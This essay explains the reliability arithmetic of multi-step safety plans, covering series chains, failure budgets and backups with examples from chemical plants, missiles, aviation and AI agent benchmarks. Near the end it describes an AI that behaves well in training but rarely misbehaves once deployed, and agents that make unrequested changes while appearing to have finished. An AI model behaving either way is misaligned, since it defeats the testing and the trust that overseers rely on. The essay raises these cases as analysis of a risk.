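# How reliable each step of a multi-step safety plan must be

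## What a chain of steps is and how its chances multiply

Many plans succeed only if every part succeeds. A missile, for example, hits its target only if the motor, the guidance system and the fuse all work. In reliability engineering, the field that studies how often systems do what their designers intend, the chance that such a system works is the product of the chances that each part works. The same arithmetic applies to plans made of human decisions, including plans to prevent accidents in chemical plants or to keep advanced AI systems under control. Because the product of numbers below one shrinks quickly as more are multiplied, a plan can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to succeed.

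Suppose a chemical plant has a three-step plan for stopping gas leaks. A sensor must detect the gas, an operator must respond to the warning, and a valve must close. Each step works nine times in ten. Out of 1,000 leaks, the sensor detects 900, the operator responds to nine-tenths of those, or 810, and the valve closes in nine-tenths of those, or 729. The plan succeeds only 73% of the time, although each step works 90% of the time, because the plan fails if any step fails. The sensor misses 100 leaks, the operator doesn't respond to another 90, and the valve doesn't close for another 81, so 271 leaks are not stopped.

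### The terms and the general rule

A *step* is one part of a plan that either works or fails. A *chain* is a set of steps that must all work for the plan to work; engineers say such parts are "in series". The *per-step reliability*, written p, is the chance that a step works given that all earlier steps worked. *Overall success*, written P, is the chance that every step works, and the *target* is the overall success the planner requires.

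These numbers have no meaning until the planner has decided what counts as working. *Concepts and Laws of Probability*, a textbook chapter on industrial process safety, uses the example of a fire alarm that sounds in 99.8% of real fires and stays silent 99.3% of the time when there is no fire. Engineers call the first figure the alarm's dependability and the second its security. Only dependability belongs in a chain whose purpose is to get people out of a burning building. Time and conditions matter as well. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, defined reliability as the chance that a part performs its required function, under operational conditions, for a specified time. A rocket motor that is 99% reliable for one minute on a test stand may be much less reliable over five minutes in flight.

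For a chain of three steps, A, B and C, the general rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each further step in a chain adds one factor, which is the chance that the step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. This rule follows from the meaning of "given". The chance of B given A is the share of cases with A in which B also happens, so multiplying that share by the chance of A gives the chance of both. The rule always holds, whatever causes the steps to fail and whether or not they fail for related reasons.

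The version in most engineering textbooks is narrower. It needs *independence*, the assumption that one step's outcome tells nothing about another's. Under independence the chance of B given A is simply the chance of B, so an engineer can test the sensors in one laboratory and the valves in another and multiply the results. If the steps are also equally reliable, the rule for n steps shrinks to:

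P = pⁿ

For the gas leak, the chance that all three steps work is 0.9³ = 0.729. Carhart used this formula to show missile designers that 50 parts in series, each 99% reliable, give an overall reliability of 60%, and that 300 such parts give 5%. The formula can also be solved for the reliability each step needs to meet an overall target.

### What independence adds

Assuming that the steps are independent can change the result. Suppose the sensor, the operator and the valve each work 90% of the time when tested separately, but some plants are well maintained throughout and others are badly maintained throughout. A working sensor is then evidence of a well-run plant, so the operator's chance of working might rise to 96% once the sensor has worked, and the valve's to 98% once both have. The general rule gives 0.9 × 0.96 × 0.98, or about 85%, compared with 73% if the steps were independent. Success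 at one step can also lower the chance of success at another. For example, a large leak is easy to detect but hard to shut off, so the valve might be less likely to work when the sensor has worked.

The success rates of the individual steps determine only a range for the plan's success rate. If three steps each fail in 10% of attempts, the plan succeeds 70% of the time when no two failures occur in the same attempt, and 90% of the time when all three always fail together. Independence gives a result near the bottom of this range, as it generally does for reliable steps, because independent failures seldom overlap. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore underestimate a plan's chances by much more than they can overestimate them. This is one source of the dispute over whether multiplying estimates makes plans look worse than they are.

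The planner chooses where one step ends and the next begins. They could split "the operator responds" into noticing the warning and pressing the right button. The split doesn't change the plant, so the estimate of overall success should stay at 73%, as it does if each half is given about 95%. If the planner assigns 90% to each half out of habit, the estimate falls to 66%. The number of steps therefore means little until someone has estimated the reliability of each step as the plan defines it.

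Chances also multiply in a plan that someone will carry out only once. *Concepts and Laws of Probability* states that probabilities are precise for large samples and virtually meaningless for single events. That is too strict for planning, because a person with one attempt still has to decide how far to trust it. In that case, the probabilities measure confidence instead of frequency. Someone who is 90% confident of the first step, and would be 90% confident of the second if the first worked, is committed to 81% confidence that both will work, whether or not anyone ever repeats the plan.

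### Chains and backups

Parts can also be arranged as *backups*, or *in parallel*, so that only one of them needs to work. If two independent parts have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, a chain that needs both works with a chance of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. As backups, they fail only when both fail, which has a chance of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the arrangement works with a chance of 0.99.

| Arrangement | What must happen | Calculation | Overall success |
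|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (series) | Both parts work | 0.95 × 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Backup (parallel) | At least one part works | 1 − (0.05 × 0.2) | 0.99 |

The gap between series and parallel reliability widens with more parts. In an example from Auburn University lecture notes, four parts that each have a reliability of 0.95 give about 0.81 in series and 0.99999375 in parallel. Carhart illustrated the practical benefit of a backup with a missile guidance system that worked 75% of the time. Installing two, so that one takes over if the other fails, raises the figure to 94% without improving the parts themselves. He added that the device that switches between them must also be reliable. This device is a new step in series with the pair.

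Whether parts form a chain depends on their purpose, not their physical layout. Chemical plants sometimes have two shut-off valves, one behind the other in the same pipe. Closing either valve stops the flow, so the valves back each other up when the purpose is to stop a leak. They form a chain when the purpose is to restart the flow, because both must open.

*Concepts and Laws of Probability* gives such a pair failure chances of 0.0002 and 0.0003, which multiply to a 6 in 100 million chance that both fail. The textbook then supposes that residue builds up in the pipe and jams both valves. This is a *common cause*, one fault or circumstance that makes several parts fail together, and it leaves the pair hardly better than one valve. Common causes have opposite effects on the two arrangements. If the failures of the earlier parts, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8, overlap as much as possible,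 the chain's reliability rises from 0.76 to 0.80, while the backup arrangement's falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

### Why a chain can be weaker than its weakest link

People often judge a plan by its most doubtful step, following the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The proverb is correct as an upper limit, because a plan cannot succeed unless its weakest step works, so its chance of success cannot exceed that step's chance. Carhart used the proverb in this sense in the same paper in which he multiplied the chances of 300 good parts working and got 5%.

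The proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link can lead people to badly overestimate the chain's reliability. Even when the weakest step works, the stronger ones can still fail, and each further reduces the share of attempts that succeed. *Concepts and Laws of Probability* works through a system of six necessary parts with reliabilities of 91%, 92%, 96%, 95%, 93% and 92%. The reliability of the whole system is the product of these, 65.3%, which is well below the 91% of its weakest part.

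The proverb does fit an actual iron chain, because every link bears the same load. If the strengths of the links are known and only the load varies, any load that breaks a stronger link would also break the weakest, so the stronger links do not make the chain more likely to fail. This is the extreme case of a common cause. The parts of a missile mostly do not share one load, so a vacuum tube can burn out while the fuel pump keeps working, and vice versa.

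### Lusser's law

Germany's missile engineers met the problem during the Second World War while developing the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried a bomb, and the V-2, a ballistic rocket. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, report that the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launching pad or came down in the English Channel, despite their high-quality parts. By Carhart's count, two of the first 18 V-2s succeeded. The V-2 had about 30,000 parts, and its makers introduced some 62,000 changes during production before it reached a reliability of 75 or 80% in the attacks on London and Antwerp.

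The most detailed account of how the engineers came to multiply reliabilities comes from Bazovsky's *Reliability Theory and Practice* (1961), as summarised in a textbook footnote on the website Technocrazed. The V-1's design team first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest part, but it proved less reliable because "stronger" parts also failed. The engineers then used the average of the parts' reliabilities, even though an average can never be lower than the weakest value. For the six-part system above, this would have raised the forecast from 91% to 93%, when the true reliability is 65%. A mathematician, Erich Pieruschka, then helped them formulate the product rule, which is now named after Robert Lusser, an engineer on the V-1. The missile eventually reached a reliability of 75%.

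Accounts of the episode disagree about who did what, on which missile and when. Høyland and Rausand do not mention Pieruschka and describe Lusser as a mathematician who consulted for Wernher von Braun's V-1 group. The archive notes to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Robert Lusser Collection* describe him as an aircraft designer who worked on the V-1 and was von Braun's rival. Von Braun's group is known for the V-2, so the consultant story may confuse two programmes. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, places the discovery in V-2 testing, though he agrees that it replaced a "weak link" model. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* lists Lusser's work on V-1 testing under 1941 and credits Pieruschka only with studies of how best to fund missile reliability.

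The Huntsville archive gives a much later date for the law. Lusser moved to the United States in 1948 and, according to the archive, developed his method of predicting reliability after he joined von Braun's rocket team in Alabama in 1953. But missile engineers were already multiplying chances by July 1952, the date of Carhart's figures for 50 and 300 parts. Lusser may have used the idea in some form during the war and developed it into a full method in Huntsville. Pieruschka's contribution is harder to establish. He knew the subject and published a textbook, *Principles of Reliability* (1963), but the claim that he supplied the mathematics rests largely on Bazovsky. Mathematicians had applied the multiplication to games of chance since the seventeenth century, and the missile programmes made a habit of applying it to machines.

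Lusser concluded from his law that "man can never go to the moon" because too much could go wrong, according to the journalist Reid Collins, who interviewed him in the mid-1950s and recalls the remark in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*. Astronauts first walked on the moon in July 1969, and Apollo crews landed on six of the seven missions that set out to do so, which was probably not just luck. The multiplication is sound, so Lusser must have either used the wrong numbers or treated the system as a simple chain when it had backups and crews able to make repairs. Collins still thought Lusser was right about the danger. He was writing after the loss of Columbia in 2003, by which time the United States had lost two of its five space shuttles, with everyone aboard.

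If the steps of a plan are independent and equally reliable, a planner who has set a target for the whole plan can calculate how reliable each step must be with one line of algebra. Lusser's forecast raises the harder question of when the steps of a real plan are close enough to such a chain for this to be the right calculation.

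## How reliable each step must be for a given overall target

A planner who has set a target for a whole plan can find the reliability that each step needs by running the multiplication backwards. If n steps are equally reliable, overall success is P = pⁿ. Taking the nth root of both sides gives:

p = P^(1/n)

If the target for the three-step gas-leak plan is 72.9%, each step must work 90% of the time, because the cube root of 0.729 is 0.9. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a 1998 US Department of Defense reliability handbook, uses the same numbers for a communication system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder. The handbook suggests setting the same requirement for each part when engineers know little more about a system than how many parts it has in series.

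The formula holds even for related steps, as long as p is each step's chance of working given that all earlier steps worked.

For four lengths of chain and four targets, each step needs the following reliability:

| Number of steps | 50% target | 90% target | 95% target | 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.06% | 97.91% | 98.98% | 99.80% |
| 10 | 93.30% | 98.95% | 99.49% | 99.90% |
| 24 | 97.15% | 99.56% | 99.79% | 99.96% |
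| 100 | 99.31% | 99.89% | 99.95% | 99.99% |

Most of these percentages look alike, so the differences are clearer as failure counts. In a ten-step plan with a 50% target, each step can fail at most about 67 times in 1,000 attempts. With a 90% target the limit is about 10, and with a 99% target it is about one. Raising the target from 50% to 99% roughly doubles the plan's chance of success, but each step must fail about one sixty-seventh as often. For the same target, each step in a 100-step plan can fail only about a tenth as often as each step in a ten-step plan.

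The V-2 rocket, for example, had 30,000 parts and eventually reached a reliability of 75 or 80%. If every part had been necessary and equally reliable, 75% reliability would mean that each part failed in only about one launch in 104,000. The real parts were neither equally reliable nor all essential, so this figure is only a rough guide to what the engineers had to achieve.

### The failure budget

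Few people can work out a tenth root in their heads, but there is a simpler rule that is nearly as accurate. The *failure budget* is one minus the target, or the total chance of failure that the steps may share. Dividing it equally among n steps gives:

p ≈ 1 − (1 − P)/n

For a ten-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step must work about 99% of the time, because the 10% allowed for failure is divided evenly among the ten steps. The exact formula gives 98.95%.

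The rule works because rare failures seldom overlap, so the plan's chance of failure is nearly the sum of the steps' chances. Suppose each step of the gas-leak plan fails 1% of the time. Out of 1,000 leaks, the sensor misses 10, the operator fails to respond to 1% of the remaining 990, and the valve fails to close for 1% of the rest. The plan fails to stop 29.7 leaks on average, close to the 30 that addition gives. The gap is wider with the original 10% failure rates, where addition gives 300 instead of 271, because the 100 leaks the sensor misses never reach the operator or the valve.

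Adding the steps' failure probabilities can only overstate the plan's chance of failure, so dividing the allowed failure probability equally among the steps never sets the per-step requirement too low. It sets the requirement noticeably too high when the overall target is low. With ten steps and a 50% target, it requires each step to be 95% reliable, when 93.3% would be enough. With a 99% target, the two figures differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

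Software engineers use such budgets to keep online services running. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, describe the practice at Google, where most services have a target of 99.99% availability. This leaves an "error budget" of 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year. In their example, a service depends on five others, each of which may be down 0.001% of the time. Together these five may be down for 26 minutes a year, which leaves 27 minutes for the service's own faults.

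The engineers then divide the 27 minutes again, which turns the yearly target into time limits that a particular person can try to meet. They expect one complete outage a year and three that each affect a fifth of the service. Together these equal 1.6 complete outages, so each outage can last about 17 minutes. Monitoring software gets two minutes to detect the problem, the engineer on call gets five to start investigating, and ten remain for the repair.

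The same article gives a rule of thumb, the "rule of the extra 9", that anything a service cannot work without should have one more nine in its reliability than the service, such as 99.999% for a 99.99% service. The rule follows from dividing up the service's allowed failures. Google's services typically have five to ten such dependencies, and if these share half the allowed failures equally, each may fail only a tenth to a twentieth as often as the service.

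Treynor and colleagues argue that a necessary part does the same damage when it fails wherever it sits in the hierarchy, so the reliability it needs doesn't rise by another nine with each level down the chain. They also count a part only once if several others rely on it. In the chemical plant, if the sensor, the warning light and the valve all need the same power supply, the supply takes one share of the budget, because counting it three times would make the plan look worse than it is.

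Aircraft safety rules use similar arithmetic but allow a much smaller total risk. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million flying hours. If a large aircraft has 100 possible system failures that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share for each is one in a billion hours. The 100 is a round assumption, and with 200 such failures each share would be half as large.

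### How many steps a given reliability can carry

Planners often know roughly how reliable their steps are and want to know how long the plan can be. Solving the same formula for n gives:

n = ln P ÷ ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the planner rounds the result down to a whole number. For high targets, dividing the allowed chance of overall failure by each step's chance of failing gives nearly the same answer. For example, a plan with a 10% allowed chance of failure can have about ten steps that each fail 1% of the time.

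| Reliability of each step | Steps before falling below 50% | Steps before falling below 90% | Steps before falling below 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

Making each step fail a tenth as often lets a plan have about ten times as many steps for the same overall target. The table also shows how much people can overestimate a plan's reliability when they judge its steps one at a time. Most people would call a step that works 95% of the time reliable, but a plan with a 90% target can have only two such steps.

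Small errors in estimating each step's reliability also compound. If a planner believes that each of ten steps is 99% reliable but each is really 98% reliable, the plan's chance of success is 82%, not the 90% the planner expects.

### Dividing the budget among unequal steps

Equal shares are easy to calculate but seldom sensible. According to *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a prime weakness of the method is that it ignores how difficult each part's goal is to achieve. A planner can instead give difficult steps a larger share of the budget and easy steps a smaller one, as long as the total stays the same.

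Suppose the chemical plant writes out its gas-leak plan in more detail and finds ten necessary steps. The target is 90%, so the failure budget is 10%. The plant's managers think that the operator will fail to respond at least 4% of the time, however good the training, and that the sensor will miss 2% of leaks. These two steps use 6 of the budget's 10 percentage points. The other eight steps are simple mechanical or electrical ones, and the remaining 4 points allow each to fail 0.5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995⁸ = 90.4% of the time.

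Now suppose the operator responds to only 90% of warnings. This step alone accounts for the entire 10% failure rate the target allows, so the plan can reach its target only if the other nine steps never fail. Even if each of the nine worked 99.9% of the time, overall success would be 89.2%. With the sensor and the eight simple steps as reliable as planned, it would be 84.7%.

The managers could respond in several ways:

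| Version of the plan | Operator | Sensor | Each of the other eight steps | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 96% | 98% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| Operator less reliable than planned | 90% | 98% | 99.5% | 84.7% |
| Same, with a perfect sensor | 90% | 100% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| Same, with eight perfect simple steps | 90% | 98% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Same, with half as many operator failures | 95% | 98% | 99.5% | 89.4% |

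Halving the operator's failures raises overall success more than making all eight simple steps perfect, mostly because the operator has more failures to remove. Raising reliability by one percentage point has almost the same effect at any step. It would add about 0.94 points to overall success at the operator's step and about 0.85 at a simple step, but each simple step can improve by only half a point. To reach 90% overall by improving the operator's step alone, the managers would need to raise its reliability to 95.6%.

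Weak steps are also often easier to improve. ReliaWiki's *Reliability Allocation*, a page in an online reference for reliability engineers, assumes that improvement gets harder as a part approaches its maximum possible reliability. For example, going from 90% to 91% is considerably easier than going from 99.99% to 99.999%, although the first increase is more than 100 times larger.

Improving only the weakest step may not be enough. ReliaWiki gives the example of three parts in series with reliabilities of 70%, 80% and 90%, and a goal of 85%. The system works 50.4% of the time. If engineers made the 70% part perfect, the system would still work only 72% of the time. A series system can never be more reliable than its weakest part, so the engineers have to improve every part below 85%, which here means at least the first two.

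*MIL-HDBK-338B* includes a method for deciding how far to raise each part's reliability. Engineers start with the weakest parts and bring them up to a common level, leaving alone any part that is already above it. In the handbook's example, three parts have reliabilities of 80%, 85% and 90%, and the overall target is 70%. Raising the first two parts to 88.2% and leaving the third unchanged meets the target with the least effort, provided that the same improvement takes the same effort for every part. According to the handbook, that may not be true.

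Another of the handbook's methods uses past failures as a sign of how hard it is to make each part reliable. Engineers reduce every part's failure rate by the same proportion, so each part keeps its share of the total. In the example, three parts have predicted failure rates of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.004 per hour, a total of 0.008. For the system to have a 90% chance of working for 20 hours, the total can be only about 0.005 per hour. Each part must therefore fail 37.5% less often, which gives the three parts reliabilities of about 96%, 99% and 95% over the 20 hours.

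The best method for a plan depends on why its weak steps are weak. If they have had little attention, improving them first probably takes the least effort. If they are still weak after years of work, demanding the same reliability from every step will probably set a requirement that nobody can meet. When that happens, the handbook tells engineers to change the design and divide the overall requirement again. One of its remedies is to use fewer parts, which in a plan means removing a step and giving its share of the allowed failure probability to the others.

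### What holds when the steps are related

Engineers who know only how often each step fails in separate tests can still put limits on overall success. If the steps' separate chances of failing are q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, then:

1 − (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) ≤ P ≤ the reliability of the least reliable step

If the failure chances add up to more than one, the lower limit is zero.

The upper limit matches the proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The lower limit holds because every failed attempt includes at least one failed step, so failed attempts cannot outnumber failed steps. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving in 1935 that these are the tightest possible limits when nothing is known about how the events are related.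 For any set of reliabilities, some pattern of failures reaches each limit.

Knowing only how reliable each step is can leave very wide limits on a plan's overall success. Suppose a plan has 24 steps that each work 95% of the time, an example that critics of step-by-step multiplication have also used. In 1,000 attempts, each step fails 50 times, for a total of 1,200 step failures. If these are spread out, they can spoil every attempt, making overall success zero. If all 24 steps fail in the same 50 attempts, the other 950 succeed, and overall success is 95%. If the steps fail independently, overall success is 29%.

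Overall success is much easier to judge when ten steps each work 99% of the time, because it must be between 90% and 99%, however the steps are related. In 1,000 attempts, each step fails ten times. If those failures all fall in the same attempts, only 10 attempts fail, and if they all fall in different attempts, 100 do. Independent steps give 90.4% overall success. For n equally reliable steps whose failure chances add up to no more than one, the width of the range is (n − 1) times each step's chance of failing, which is nine percentage points here.

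A planner who knows a little about how the steps are related can narrow the range. For two steps whose successes tend to go together, Ferson and colleagues replace the lower limit with the product of the two reliabilities. Components with the same manufacturer and repair history are a likely example. If each of two such steps works 95% of the time, both will work between 90.25% and 95% of the time. By the general multiplication rule, the product is also the lower limit for a longer chain, provided that success at the earlier steps never makes the next step less likely to work. The 24-step plan then has between a 29% and a 95% chance of success, and the worst case is the result for independent steps.

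The lower limit also explains why a failure budget works for related steps. If the steps' chances of failing add up to no more than the budget, the plan's chance of success cannot fall below the target. The shares can be unequal, and the planner does not need to know which steps tend to fail together. The guarantee depends on listing every necessary step and estimating each one correctly, because a forgotten step can push the total over the budget.

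Designers of automatic control systems use this guarantee when they must limit the risk that a machine breaks any of several constraints. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) divides a fixed total risk among the constraints to minimise the plan's cost function. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) adds risks in the same way to replace one overall limit with a separate limit for each constraint. In both cases the separate limits are easier to handle mathematically, and meeting all of them is enough to meet the overall limit.

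Setting targets for steps with backups takes more care. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, asks aircraft makers to list the combinations of faults that could cause a catastrophe and add up their chances. The total should be around one in a billion per flight hour or less. In one example, the chances of the seven combinations add up to about 2.2 in a billion for a flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per hour.

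Adding the seven chances is safe even if the combinations are related. But each combination consists of two or three faults that must occur together, and multiplying their chances, as the example does, assumes the faults are independent. The most likely combination pairs a fault that occurs during 2.5 flights in 10 million with a hidden fault that is present 0.4% of the time. Multiplying these gives one in a billion. If the first fault occurred only when the hidden one was present, the chance would be 2.5 in 10 million, 250 times higher. The FAA therefore calls for separate studies of whether faults are independent, including whether a fire, a bird strike or a maintenance error could cause several at once.

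Setting a failure budget for a chain requires no such studies, but the budget may be stricter than the plan needs. With ten steps and a 90% target, it allows each step to fail 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, each could fail 1.05% of the time and the plan would still meet its target, so the budget is only slightly too strict. If all ten always failed together, each could fail 10% of the time, which is ten times the rate the budget allows.

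## Why avoiding disaster asks more of each step than reaching a goal

How reliable each step must be depends on the target chosen for the whole plan. An *achievement chain* aims at a gain, such as a new drug or a working prototype. If it fails, usually only the attempt is lost, and another can follow. A *safety chain* must avert a disaster, such as a gas explosion, and its failure may be irreversible. Safety chains usually need more reliable steps because their failures do more harm, because they must work every time instead of once, and because people often discover the failures too late.

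### How the stakes set the target

Suppose a plan gains an amount B if it succeeds and loses an amount L if it fails, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the plan succeeds with chance P, its average result is P × B − (1 − P) × L. The plan is worth trying when this is above zero, which means:

P > L/(L + B)

If a company would gain £1 million from success and lose £1 million from failure, the plan needs a better than 50% chance of success. In a ten-step chain, each step must then work at least 93.3% of the time. If failure would cost £99 million instead, the plan needs a 99% chance and each step must work 99.9% of the time.

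| Size of the loss | Overall success needed | Reliability needed from each of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/99 of the gain | 1% | 63.1% |
| 1/9 of the gain | 10% | 79.4% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 93.3% |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 98.95% |
| 99 times the gain | 99% | 99.90% |
| 999 times the gain | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The top rows show why people can sensibly start ventures that will probably fail. An investor who could gain 99 times the stake can back a ten-step project even if each step has a one-in-three chance of failing. In the bottom rows, doubling the loss roughly halves the failure budget.

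The formula gives the break-even point, so a cautious planner would set a higher target. It also treats a loss of £100 million as 100 times as bad as a loss of £1 million. If the larger loss would bankrupt a company, L should be higher than the amount of money lost. But treating a disaster as infinitely bad would rule out every plan with any chance of causing it, and doing nothing too if that carried the same risk.

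Most plans can fail in several ways, some more harmful than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that most failures of AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) are benign, but some are catastrophic. It may then make sense to set a reliability target of 99% or 99.9% for avoiding catastrophic failures only, and a much lower target for the rest. Similarly, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average.

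### Repeated attempts and repeated exposure

An achievement chain often has to succeed only once, however many attempts fail first. A safety chain has to work every time the danger arises. If a plan succeeds with chance P on each of k independent occasions, then:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

Chance of success every time = Pᵏ

A ten-step chain whose steps each work 90% of the time succeeds in 35% of attempts. Over five attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 0.5% chance of succeeding all five times. An inventor whose fifth prototype works after four failures has reached the goal, but a chemical plant that stops four gas leaks and explodes on the fifth has failed to avoid disaster.

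Using a plan repeatedly has the same effect as adding steps. If a ten-step plan must work five times in a row, it is in effect a 50-step chain. The number of occasions therefore changes the requirement even when the target stays the same, as it does here at 90%:

| What must happen | Reliability needed from each of ten steps | How often each step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 90.5% | 1 time in 11 |
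| A single attempt succeeds | 98.95% | 1 time in 95 |
| All five attempts succeed | 99.79% | 1 time in 475 |
| All 1,000 attempts succeed | 99.999% | 1 time in 95,000 |

Someone pursuing a goal can also stop after the first success, but someone guarding against a danger is exposed for as long as the danger lasts. Reducing exposure is therefore an alternative to making each step more reliable. If a plant halves its number of leaks, each step of its leak plan can fail about twice as often for the same overall risk.

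The economics paper *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes similar patterns in how individual contributions to a shared good combine. Under the *best-shot* rule, the community's benefit depends only on the largest contribution, as when many people seek one overwhelmingly important prize and any of them might secure it. Under the *weakest-link* rule, the benefit depends on the smallest contribution. In Hirshleifer's example, each resident of a low-lying island builds a dike, and the sea floods everyone if the weakest dike breaks.

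The names fit repeated attempts and repeated exposure only loosely. Five attempts are less likely to all succeed than the weakest one alone, just as a chain is less reliable than its weakest step. Hirshleifer also showed that people's tendency to contribute too little to shared goods is much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. A safety chain may therefore require more of the people in it while giving them a stronger reason to do their part.

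Developers of AI agents measure both the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task (*pass@k*) and the chance that it succeeds in all k (*pass^k*). In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. By the same arithmetic, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Anthropic suggests pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that must be consistent, such as those that serve customers.

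The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave AI models 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a hotel booking. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and software checked whether the company's records ended up exactly as they should.

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
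|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 perform almost equally well on a single attempt. Kimi-K3 is the better choice for someone who can inspect 20 results and keep a correct one, but someone who needs the right result every time would do better with GPT-6 Astra. Coding agents' scores in *SWE Atlas* (2026) similarly fall by a factor of two to three when the agents must succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

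These results also show that the two formulas can be far off when attempts aren't independent. GPT-6 Astra completed 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and failed 147 on all 20. If every attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, it would complete fewer than one task in 48,000 on all 20 attempts and would almost never fail a task 20 times. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, partly because some tasks are harder for the model than others. Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent, and repeated exposure does less damage. The five attempts at the ten-step plan have an 88% chance of producing a success only if one failure doesn't make the next more likely.

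### Failures that stay hidden

A failed attempt to reach a goal often leaves something of value. When a rocket fails to reach orbit, its engineers know at once, can look for the cause, and still have the launch pad and whatever they learned. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can greatly reduce the product's value. The title refers to the seals that malfunctioned and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, but Kremer also gives the example of clothing with slight imperfections, which still sells at half price.

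People working toward a goal can also stop as soon as a step fails. In one version of Kremer's model, workers inspect the product between tasks, as in Rembrandt's studio. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. Later mistakes waste more work, so firms in the model give the last tasks to their most skilled workers. In a safety chain, an early failure is often as harmful as a late one. A gas leak can cause the same explosion whether the sensor misses it or the valve fails to stop it.

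The sensor might also have been broken for months before the leak. Aviation engineers call such hidden faults *latent failures*, and the FAA requires aircraft makers to eliminate significant ones where practical. If a hidden fault and one other fault could together cause a catastrophe, the hidden one should be present no more than 0.1% of the time. The other should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, so that an aircraft already carrying the hidden fault still has some protection.

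The FAA's example of seven dangerous combinations of faults meets the overall limit but breaks the rule on hidden faults. One fault can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours, so the FAA calculates that it is present 0.4% of the time. If mechanics checked for it every 250 hours, the figure would fall to 0.1%.

Attempts to reach a goal can also fail without anyone noticing, and then the chance to try again is of little use. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts at their business tasks. In 67% of them, the agent had changed the records, ended the conversation normally and received no explicit error from the last tool it used. Anyone who watched only the messages and tool calls would probably have thought the work was complete. In 43% of the failed attempts, the records contained a change that nobody had asked for.

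A failure can also be too rare to appear in testing. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler, an AI researcher, describes a deliberate case. An AI system that behaved well in training while pursuing another goal might misbehave at random, but so rarely that the misbehavior would probably appear in wide use and not in training. If it misbehaved once in a million uses, 10,000 trials would have a 1% chance of revealing the problem, while ten million uses would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

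### How regulators set numerical targets

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power have had to put numbers on acceptable risk. The FAA sets limits for failures of an aircraft's systems according to how much harm they would do:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 1 in 100,000 |
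| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each increase in severity divides the acceptable chance by 100, so a catastrophic failure must be a million times rarer than a minor one. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues calculate for AI agents multiplies the chance of a violation by its severity, but it gives a high-severity violation only four times the weight of a low-severity one. That difference may be large enough for customer-service tasks, but it would be far too small for a system that could kill people.

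According to the FAA, the limit of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators started from the rate of severe accidents rather than weighing the benefits of flying against the deaths. They put that rate at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of the accidents. This gave the overall limit of one in 10 million hours, and one in a billion is a hundredth of it. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed under them and its other rules have been acceptably safe in service.

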